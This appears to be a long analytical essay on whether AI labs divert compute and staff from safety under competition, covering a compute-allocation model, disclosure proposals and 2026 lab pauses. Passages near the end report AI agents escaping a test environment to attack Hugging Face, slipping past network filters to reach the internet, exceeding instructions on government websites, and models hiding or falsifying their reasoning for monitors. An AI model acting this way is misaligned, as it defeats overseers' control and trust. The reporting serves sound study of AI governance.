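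The result depends on the assumption that researchers learn as much from a given safety share at the start of the period as at the end. If better models make safety research more productive, that is a reason to delay some of it. Gan tested a threefold rise in productivity over the period and found that early work was still better. Productivity would have to rise more than about 3.2-fold before the advice could change, and even that might not be enough. The tenfold speed-up in Greenblatt's optimistic scenario would exceed that threshold if safety work sped up as much. Gan also assumes that learning depends on the fraction of compute that goes to safety, not the amount, so a 5% share produces no more knowledge after the lab's total compute has grown eightfold.

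### Which results depend on the assumed risks

The probabilities in the tables follow from assumptions about risk and shouldn't be read as forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which also guessed that the risk would fall to 40% if labs had to make a convincing safety case. Gan treats that 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start and works out how productive safety research must be for a pause to help that much. The model's optimistic estimate of that productivity therefore comes largely from one group's guess and Gan's interpretation of it.

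The advice about where to take compute from is less sensitive to these guesses. The break-even point stays at 63.5% whether the risk at full speed is 75%, 25% or 5%. It moves by only a few percentage points when Gan changes how the hazard is divided between h and k, or when in the period the hazard occurs. But if safety research is only a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, slowing capabilities work removes less hazard than taking the same compute from customers, because the lab spends more time with dangerous models and learns little from the extra time.

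The estimated level of risk depends most on the assumption that the danger ends with the 18 months, perhaps because AI that is still under control can help align its successors. In one of Gan's alternative cases, the danger continues and the probability of catastrophe is 99% even with the extra safety compute. Readers who doubt the assumption have very little reason to rely on the fall from 75% to 51%.

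Gan also considers a single lab under a regulator that can see and enforce how the lab uses its compute. Competitors are represented only by a 12-month limit on delays, so they don't respond to the lab's actions. The model is therefore useful for comparing policies, but it can't show whether a lab in a close race would adopt one.

### Calls for a fixed safety share

The simplest policy is a fixed minimum share for safety. Gan cites a 2024 paper in which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues call for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its compute to alignment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that Anthropic has discussed reserving compute for safety and limiting the share available to AI research agents.

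A third of a budget is not the same as a third of compute, because budgets also pay for salaries. In Gan's model, safety and capabilities research together use 55% of the lab's compute, so giving safety a third of research compute would raise its share of the total from 5% to 18.3%. If capabilities work supplied all of the difference, its share would fall from 50% to 36.7%. Safety learning would then speed up by about 46%, capabilities work would run at 86% of its old pace, and the lab would finish a little under two months late. That is a modest delay for nearly four times the safety compute, but it would matter much more to a lab whose competitors were a month behind.

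A constant share loses some of the possible benefit (the difference between 57.7% and 51.0% in the first table), but a regulator can set it without knowing much. Gan tested ten assumptions about how safety research works, and in each of them a constant share chosen in advance came within 0.3 percentage points of the best constant share chosen with full knowledge. The loss was much larger when safety work might also speed up capabilities, reaching about six points in the main comparison. The dispute about what counts as safety therefore matters for setting a good share, because a regulator needs to know how much the "safety" projects help capabilities, and a lab's compute logs don't record that.

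### The proposal to reallocate and disclose compute

Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project would limit capabilities work directly instead of setting a minimum for safety. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published in November, they give two invented examples of how a company might divide its compute:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
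|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Everything else, including safety research and idle chips | 15% | 29% |

The 66% includes 2% that serves customers but also produces data for training new models. Most of the compute taken from capabilities work goes to serving customers, so the company could earn more from its existing models while it slowed down. A company might accept this more readily than a pause that left its chips idle.

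By Gan's pace equation, a rough guide, cutting the capabilities share of compute from 66% to 20% would multiply the lab's pace by the square root of 20/66, or about 0.55. The lab would still work at more than half its old speed. The limit would also weaken as the lab's total compute grew. If compute doubles every six months, then after about ten months 20% of the lab's compute is as much as 66% was when the limit began. To hold capabilities compute down for longer, the permitted share would have to keep falling.

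The company would log every task that uses its chips, with details such as who ran it, which model it used and how long it took. It would convert use of different kinds of chip to a common unit, then use AI and human reviewers to separate capabilities work from everything else. Dean and Larsen count anything that helps capabilities at all as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an error estimate and descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as non-capabilities work.

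Figures reported every two weeks would show trends that Anthropic's single week of data cannot, and the project descriptions would let outsiders judge whether the labels were reasonable. Anthropic seems open to the general idea. It says compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and could become important to any effort to pace AI development (Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

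An outside auditor would verify each disclosure, and the company would have to list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Dean and Larsen also want false reports to carry legal consequences. They suggest putting the figures first in the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and later moving them into financial reports. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six AI and chip companies made in September 2026, already provides for independent auditors. But Gan points out that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research, so those auditors have no compute target to check.

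Companies could still game the disclosures, and Dean and Larsen think the basic version is too weak to verify a slowdown. They believe stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditors. If that means 6% of all compute, the error is small compared with a cut from 66% to 20%, but larger than the 4% that goes to non-capabilities research in their example without pacing. The audits could therefore show that a lab had sharply reduced its capabilities work, but might not show whether it had doubled its safety research.

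## Has competition taken compute and staff from safety work?

Competition has probably taken some resources from safety work, but the public evidence doesn't show how much. People who knew the work of OpenAI's best-known alignment team say the company repeatedly refused the team's requests for compute. Anthropic says its competitors' likely behaviour was a main reason it gave up a promise to pause. Most of the team closures and resignations cited as further evidence have other plausible explanations. No lab has published the share of its resources that went to safety before and after a rival caught up.

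### Why a lab might cut safety to win

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first and that AGI might cause a catastrophe.

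A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows the incentive. Two labs compete for a prize worth 100, and each has a 50% chance of winning, so the race is worth 50 to each on average. If one lab moves resources from safety to speed, its chance of winning rises to 55%, but it also creates a 1% chance of a catastrophe in which it gets nothing. The race is then worth 0.99 × 55, or about 54.5, to that lab, so the lab gains from the move.

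A lab that is far ahead has less to gain from the same move. Suppose it would raise the lab's chance of winning from 95% to 95.5%. With the 1% chance of catastrophe, the lab's expected value would fall from 95 to about 94.5, so it does better to leave the resources where they are. In general, a move that raises a lab's chance of winning from p to p′ increases its expected value as long as the added chance of catastrophe is below 1 − p/p′. That limit is about 9% for the lab in the even race and about 0.5% for the leader.

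Neither sum includes the harm to everyone else. If a catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm to the rest of the world on the same scale, a 1% chance of one is an expected harm of 100, more than twenty times what the first lab gains.

The rival can make the same move. The next table gives the first lab's expected value in each case, assuming that each move adds its own 1% chance of catastrophe and that the odds of winning are the same whether both labs make the move or neither does.

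| | Rival keeps its resources in safety | Rival moves them to speed |
|---|---|---|
| Lab keeps its resources in safety | 50 | 44.6 |
| Lab moves them to speed | 54.5 | 49.0 |

The lab and its rival each do better by moving their resources, whatever the other does, so both end up with 49 when they could have had 50. Both would gain from a rule that bound them both. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that limits on resources, devices that let firms commit themselves, mergers, and a cautious public developer could each help in some circumstances.

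They also find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts more of it to speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it comes. The example suggests one reason, which is that a lab with only a 20% chance of winning has little to lose. If cutting safety would raise that chance to 25%, the lab gains from doing so at any risk of catastrophe below 20%.

In the model, firms race once the market exceeds a critical size, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. They do so because a firm that drops out is still exposed to a catastrophe caused by a rival. Suppose winning is worth 100 if all goes well, every firm loses 300 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 30% whoever wins. Winning is then worth 70 − 90 = −20, while letting a rival win is worth −90. The firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but it would rather build it first than let a rival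 do so.

The trade-off between speed and safety is less strict in practice than in the model, since some work, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, helps with both. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that more powerful models also follow users' intentions better most of the time (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). If so, race pressure protects the safety work that customers notice. The work most likely to lose compute and staff would be on dangers that no customer has met yet, such as scheming by future models.

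### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, led the team with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". By May 2024, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had closed the team.

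*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) gives the fullest account, based on conversations with about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI reset its compute budget every quarter, and between budgets researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects, but senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. According to these sources, the vice president of research delivered the refusals, and the chief technology officer was among those who made the decisions. Neither replied to Kahn.

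The team did publish some research, including a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, a problem Anthropic later used to test its automated researchers. One source told Kahn that the shortage of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Leike publicly made the same complaint as Kahn's anonymous sources. After resigning, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was reassigning them within the company. Fortune (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the team's work would become part of OpenAI's broader research.

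Whether OpenAI broke its promise is harder to establish, because the promise was vague. One source said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing by May 2024 and still have been on schedule under the last reading.

The promise also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so OpenAI could have kept it in full while the share of its total compute going to safety fell steeply. If a lab's total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes in the model described earlier, 20% of the starting amount is only 5% of the total after one year, about 1.3% after two, and less than 0.1% after four.

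In the summer of 2024, OpenAI told a group of US senators that it was still upholding the commitment, which it said had always covered safety efforts across the company. The original announcement partly supports this, because it said many teams would contribute, although it called the Superalignment team OpenAI's chief bet in basic research. However, the announcement dedicated the compute to aligning superintelligence, while the reply referred to AI safety in general, which could include preventing misuse of existing chatbots. In its reply, OpenAI did not say how much compute it had provided, and the four-year period runs until July 2027.

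Kahn's reporting is good evidence that the team was short of compute, but not that competition was the reason. Five sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman and never returned to work. Without him, the team had nobody with enough influence to win arguments over compute. This looks more like internal politics than competition. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning, which would fit a company that had always put its products first.

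Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a change of research strategy toward far more testing of models then in development and less theoretical work on how to control future ones. All of these causes could have operated together, and a company under heavy competition might find it easier to test its next product than to fund research that could prove useful years later.

Safety staff also left OpenAI. The only published count comes from Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the number of people working on AGI safety had fallen within months from roughly 30 to about 16. He thought those who left were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. OpenAI defended its safety record in a statement to Goldman but gave no staff numbers. Kokotajlo's count excludes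 people working on the safety of existing models, and he said that some Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

A resignation can leave a lab with fewer alignment researchers without reducing the number in the field. Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, where he built a team that works on many of the same problems.

### Reorganisations at OpenAI in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which broke the story, explains that OpenAI had set the team up in 2024 to promote its mission of making AGI benefit everyone. That purpose was different from Superalignment's, though Gizmodo suggested that the team had succeeded Superalignment, as did 苗 (2026) in *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？*, a Chinese overview of changes in labs' safety teams. OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other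 teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Achiam, who had spent nine years on safety research at the company, resigned that July. His departure may have been a real loss, but the end of a seven-person team set up to promote OpenAI's mission is weak evidence of a cut in alignment research.

The July reorganisation affected much more of OpenAI's safety work. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

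Chen explained the decision in a memo that WIRED obtained. He wrote that demands on safety were increasing because "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner. According to WIRED, he added that coordinating safety work had never been harder, and that the new structure would involve safety staff earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches.

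The memo is first-hand evidence that a faster pace was straining the safety teams. Suppose a lab goes from three major releases a year to six without changing the size of its safety team. The team then has half as many days for each model, so each model gets less scrutiny unless the team can automate some of the testing. Chen's solution might help if safety staff used to hear about problems too late. The drawback is that one executive is now responsible both for producing new models and for the people who may need to object to them.

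In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI said these leaders report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin worries that no single team now has an overview of all the risks, which matters when a model's danger comes from a combination of abilities. The change came weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Constantin, OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing, which is a commercial motive but not quite the same as fear of a rival.

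### Resignations at Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reported that, according to Sharma, the safety team constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. In the passage of the resignation letter that appears in *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns*, Sharma wrote more generally that "we" face such pressures and that it is hard to let values govern actions, but named no competitor, product or refused request. Sharma may have meant pressure from the AI race, which is a natural reading of the letter, or something broader.

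Jacob Coxon's resignation in September drew more attention, and he was explicit about the race. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the start of his post, which accuses both OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Coxon did not call the labs' safety work fake but thought it inadequate for the pressure they were under. He said researchers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

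Coxon worked on pretraining, the main stage of training a model, so Anthropic lost a capabilities researcher when he left. The replies from the company's safety staff are better evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to develop one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there and was writing in a personal capacity, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Both have good reason to know, but they were describing why labs continue, and neither claimed that Anthropic had taken compute or staff from his team.

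Hiring complicates the count further. 苗 reports that Andrea Vallone left OpenAI and joined Anthropic's alignment team in January 2026, and that Arthur Conmy, who studied the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, announced a move to Anthropic in June. Andrej Karpathy joined Anthropic in May to use Claude to speed up pretraining research. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team advertised several posts in July. Such moves make news because the people are well known, and nobody can work out the net flow of staff from them.

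### Anthropic's promise to pause

The clearest case of competition weakening a safety measure is a change to Anthropic's scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards the company thinks it needs as its models become more capable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version, published in 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

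The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that unconditional commitment. It describes the new approach as "driven by a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

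Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in a separate post. The company had found it surprisingly hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove they could help someone make a weapon. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards in the old policy might also have been impossible for one company to achieve, in which case an unconditional promise could have meant stopping for years. The research organisation RAND had judged its highest standard of security against theft "currently not possible".

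Anthropic replaced the old promise with commitments that depend on what its rivals do. These commitments apply to models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic says it will do |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes the lead is significant |
| All competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
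| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these commitments requires a delay when the race is close and even one competitor is careless, which is when safety work will lose out, according to the argument about the crunch period. In April 2026, Anthropic amended the policy to make explicit that it can still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. The next section covers how it has used that freedom.

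In the two-lab example, this means promising to keep resources in safety work if the rival can show that it is doing the same. This promise can prevent a race that neither lab wants, but each lab needs a way to check what the other is doing. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

The change did not itself move any compute or staff, but it could affect both later. A firm promise to pause gives managers who want the next model a reason to provide safety teams with whatever they need, because unfinished safeguards delay the launch. Anthropic says the old policy worked this way and led it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons. The new policy relies on reports about the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months and on published safety goals. The company describes the goals as nonbinding, so missing one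 would be embarrassing but would not stop a training run.

### Does a careful lab need to lead?

Anthropic uses the same reasoning to justify staying at the frontier. It argues that if somebody is going to build dangerous AI anyway, it is better for a careful company to be among the leaders, where it can study the strongest models and influence other companies. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first scaling policy, and that California, New York and the European Union later began to require them.

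Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in about August 2026, thinks this reasoning speeds up the race. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Zarkesh argues that people who believe their lab is the most trustworthy have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can then justify weakening a safety policy that might make it lose its lead. When the lab advances the frontier, it puts more pressure on OpenAI and Google, which gives everyone more reason to hurry.

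According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh says this change led the company to drop its promise to pause and to reverse its decision to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which a company does not store its customers' data.

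The letter also argues that Anthropic's staff have a motive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI, because Anthropic would have less reason to stay ahead if OpenAI's intentions were better than they suppose. Zarkesh worries that this will make it harder for the labs to trust each other enough to agree on pacing. The letter still gives Anthropic considerable credit for its alignment research, its work on regulation and its recent costly decisions.

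The disagreement can be written as an inequality. Suppose that by staying in the race, a careful lab raises its chance of being first by w. Catastrophe is less likely by g if it wins instead of a rival, but its presence speeds up the race and makes catastrophe more likely by d, whoever wins. Staying lowers the overall risk if

w × g > d.

If staying raises the lab's chance of winning by 30 percentage points and g is 10 points, staying is worthwhile as long as the faster race adds less than 3 points of risk. If g is only 4 points, the limit falls to 1.2 points.

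These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured any of the three quantities. Zarkesh's psychological argument is a reason to think that employees overestimate g. Estimating d is also hard, because OpenAI and Google would have competed with each other even without Anthropic. The inequality leaves out the value of the careful lab's safety research, which counts in favour of staying if other labs use the results. Even so, a lab that is more careful than its rivals is justified in racing them only if its extra care makes up for the speed it adds.

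### Telling diversion from reorganisation

A change in the organisation chart is poor evidence either way. A lab can close a safety team and continue all of its work elsewhere, or keep the team but stop giving it chips. Comparing what happens to safety and capabilities teams at the same time would provide better evidence. Kahn's sources said that OpenAI refused Superalignment's requests, but there is no published record of how often it refused other teams' requests. This table uses invented numbers to show why the refusal rate for other teams matters.

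| | Safety requests for compute granted, before and after a rival's release | Capabilities requests granted, before and after | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 60%, then 30% | 60%, then 30% | A general shortage of compute |
| Lab B | 60%, then 30% | 60%, then 60% | Diversion from safety |
| Lab C | 60%, then 60% | 60%, then 60% | No diversion, even if the lab has merged its safety teams |

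Even in Lab B, the rival's release might not be the cause. Labs now release models so often that almost any decision comes soon after a competitor's launch. A memo from the time that mentions the rival would be stronger evidence, as would the same pattern after several launches. Pressure from investors is another possible cause, and a lab with no close rival would face it too. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, and that both need steadily better models to justify their valuations.

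A lab may also divert compute from safety work without refusing any request for it. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 10 for safety, then grows to 400 units and uses 16 for safety. The safety team has 60% more compute, but its share has fallen from 10% to 4% because only 2% of the new compute went to safety. To detect this, outsiders would have to know how a lab divides each new batch of chips.

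For mergers like OpenAI's, a record of launch decisions would be the most useful. If the new structure gives safety staff the earlier and more direct role that Chen described, they should get launches delayed or changed at least as often as before, allowing for the number of launches and how dangerous the models are. If they object as often as before but succeed less often, the merger has weakened them, even if they have kept all their compute and staff. The compute reports that Dean and Larsen want labs to publish would show how new chips were divided, but not which safety objections managers overruled.

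## Have labs slowed down or moved resources to safety?

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work between August and December 2026, and Anthropic plans to move more than 100 engineers to safety. This is evidence against the view that labs cut safety as the stakes rise. But the slowdowns were short or narrow, and much of the labs' research continued.

| Slowdown | What stopped | What continued | Length |
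|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks, but longer for its largest run |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Work that did not involve those models | 20 September to 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Other research | At least six weeks |
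| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Use of those models inside the company | Until safeguards catch up |
| Anthropic, future models | Capabilities research using each new frontier model | Research using older models | 14 days per model |

### OpenAI's two pauses

Two events led to the August pause. The first was the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models also broke into four other services, according to Fortune (2026). Then, on 7 August, OpenAI decided that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a frontier lab had publicly slowed a model because of cyber risk.

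OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company slowed development after the attack. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then reviewed the remaining tasks one by one. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while staff secured the research systems and extended the monitoring. On 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold, along with many Astra projects. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment projects to the new, more secure systems first, so safety teams should have been among the first to resume work.

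OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figures. Other evidence suggests the disruption was limited. Fortune (2026) reported in September that experiments per researcher at OpenAI had reached a record in mid-August. These could all have been small experiments, but ordinary research clearly hadn't stopped. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and set out stronger safeguards for its release. Ten days later, demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to save compute (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

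The September pause began with a training run in which an agent learning to search the web was meant to use only a stored copy. On 20 September, the agent found a gap in the network filters, reached the live internet and used a public chatbot. OpenAI admitted that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't do this, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system again by attacking it.

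OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, but most of the work may have stopped for only about six days. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company decided to halt development on 25 September, hours after disclosing another set of incidents. Agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer, and one had found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

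The pause probably interrupted safety work too. Alignment tests are a kind of evaluation, and agents need tools to run experiments. Stopping evaluations and tool use would have halted most automated safety research on OpenAI's strongest models, apart from work on the repair.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said OpenAI was still working towards full safety cases. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. In the incident described earlier, stopping a run took two and a half hours, but the two times are not directly comparable because the longer one is counted from when a person began investigating, not from an order.

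### Anthropic's delay, wait and release pause

Constantin reported that when OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. A month later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of his two essays on pacing, Amodei argued that the whole industry should. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned swarm of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

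He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, but wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. The only step in his plan that Anthropic took alone in September was committing to embedded evaluators.

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced the delay but still rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "infeasible and undesirable". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as explaining that the company first wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights. He said that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend it if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

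Each time Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei called the wait an experiment and a small first step towards a legal speed limit on self-improving AI, and suggested 60 to 90 days for the legal limit.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. This affects customers more than researchers, because staff can still work with an unreleased model. It also frees the chips that would have served the model to customers, so a release pause on its own could speed up capabilities research.

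Anthropic's scaling policy doesn't seem to have required the training delay. The policy demands little in a close race, and Amodei describes American labs as rarely more than a few months apart. That Anthropic delayed anyway is some evidence against the fear that a lab without a binding promise would never pause.

The delay may also have fit Anthropic's existing training schedule. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and was going to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. A record of how Anthropic used its chips between November and January would settle the question.

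### How many people moved to safety?

*Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to reassign more than 100 additional engineers to its safety team. This is the only published figure. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post interpreted Amodei's essay to mean that a significant number of researchers were moving from capabilities to alignment and safety, but Deutscher doesn't say which teams the engineers will come from. Any reassignment to the safety team helps safety, but moving engineers who were improving training methods would also slow capabilities.

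A hundred engineers is about four times the number of people who remained on OpenAI's Superalignment team when it closed. But moving them to safety may not raise the share of staff who work on it for long. Suppose 200 of a lab's 2,000 technical staff (10%) work on safety. Moving another 100 to safety raises the share to 15%, but it falls back to 10% if the lab then hires 1,000 people for other work.

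Some of Anthropic's extra effort is also going into security. Deutscher reports that the company is replacing outside software with its own code to make its model weights harder to steal. This security work is useful because slowing down would achieve little if a less careful developer could steal the weights, but it doesn't make a model's goals more reliable.

Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety during its August pause. The clearest measure of that shift is the amount of compute the new monitoring system uses, as discussed earlier.

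### Why six weeks can amount to three days

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race this close. The AI Futures Project's model implies that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and adds that it is probably slightly too low.

Both can be right because they measure different things. Amodei's claim is about how soon Anthropic's next big model arrives compared with its rivals' models. If Anthropic leads by three months, or about 13 weeks, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of that lead.

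Lifland's estimate is about when AI becomes dangerous, and most of the research that leads to that point continues during the delay. Staff keep improving their training methods, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they have learned by then. The main loss is that researchers get the new model's help later. Suppose it would make their work 6% faster. Getting it six weeks late then sets them back 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days. This calculation is much simpler than the AI Futures Project's, but it shows how delaying a training run can delay dangerous AI by much less.

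Six weeks is therefore a substantial delay if the labs are competing to launch the best model, but Anthropic has given up very little if they are competing to automate AI research.

It also falls far short of the extra year or two that Amodei wanted for alignment work. If each such delay postpones danger by two or three days, a one-year postponement would take about 120 to 180 of them. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, probably with an agreement between the United States and China, and would like AI research to pause as soon as possible.

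The 14-day wait could have a larger effect because it applies to one model after another. The AI Futures Project estimates that if Anthropic keeps it up throughout the transition to much more capable AI, full automation of AI research will arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. It estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. A lab that waited only after major new models could avoid much of the delay by improving its models in smaller steps.

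Moving staff could add more safety work than the training delay does. A lab with 300 safety staff gains 900 person-days if dangerous AI arrives three days later. One hundred transferred engineers could do that much work in nine days, once they had learned the job. The delay also lets Anthropic finish some of its safeguards before it starts training the model that needs them.

### What staff said about unreleased models

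On 24 November, six days before Amodei's second essay, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the safety debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. In internal tests, the models had become difficult or impossible to control. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning, or wrote a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

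The people Mills spoke to disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. There was also a debate about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Employees who knew the possible consequences of releasing the models said they feared executives would put profit before safety, and several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

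These sources are anonymous, and worried employees have more reason than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter. Mills doesn't say how many people held each view. But Anthropic's Evan Hubinger had made a similar point publicly in September, writing that development was becoming too fast for the company to keep safe. That month Axios also quoted his estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade.

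Neither company disputed the account in its reply to Mills. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's said the hardest safety work was still to come and that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". If the staff are right, the shortfall in safety work was still growing in late 2026, even though both labs had slowed down and were putting more into safety.

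### Why did the labs slow down?

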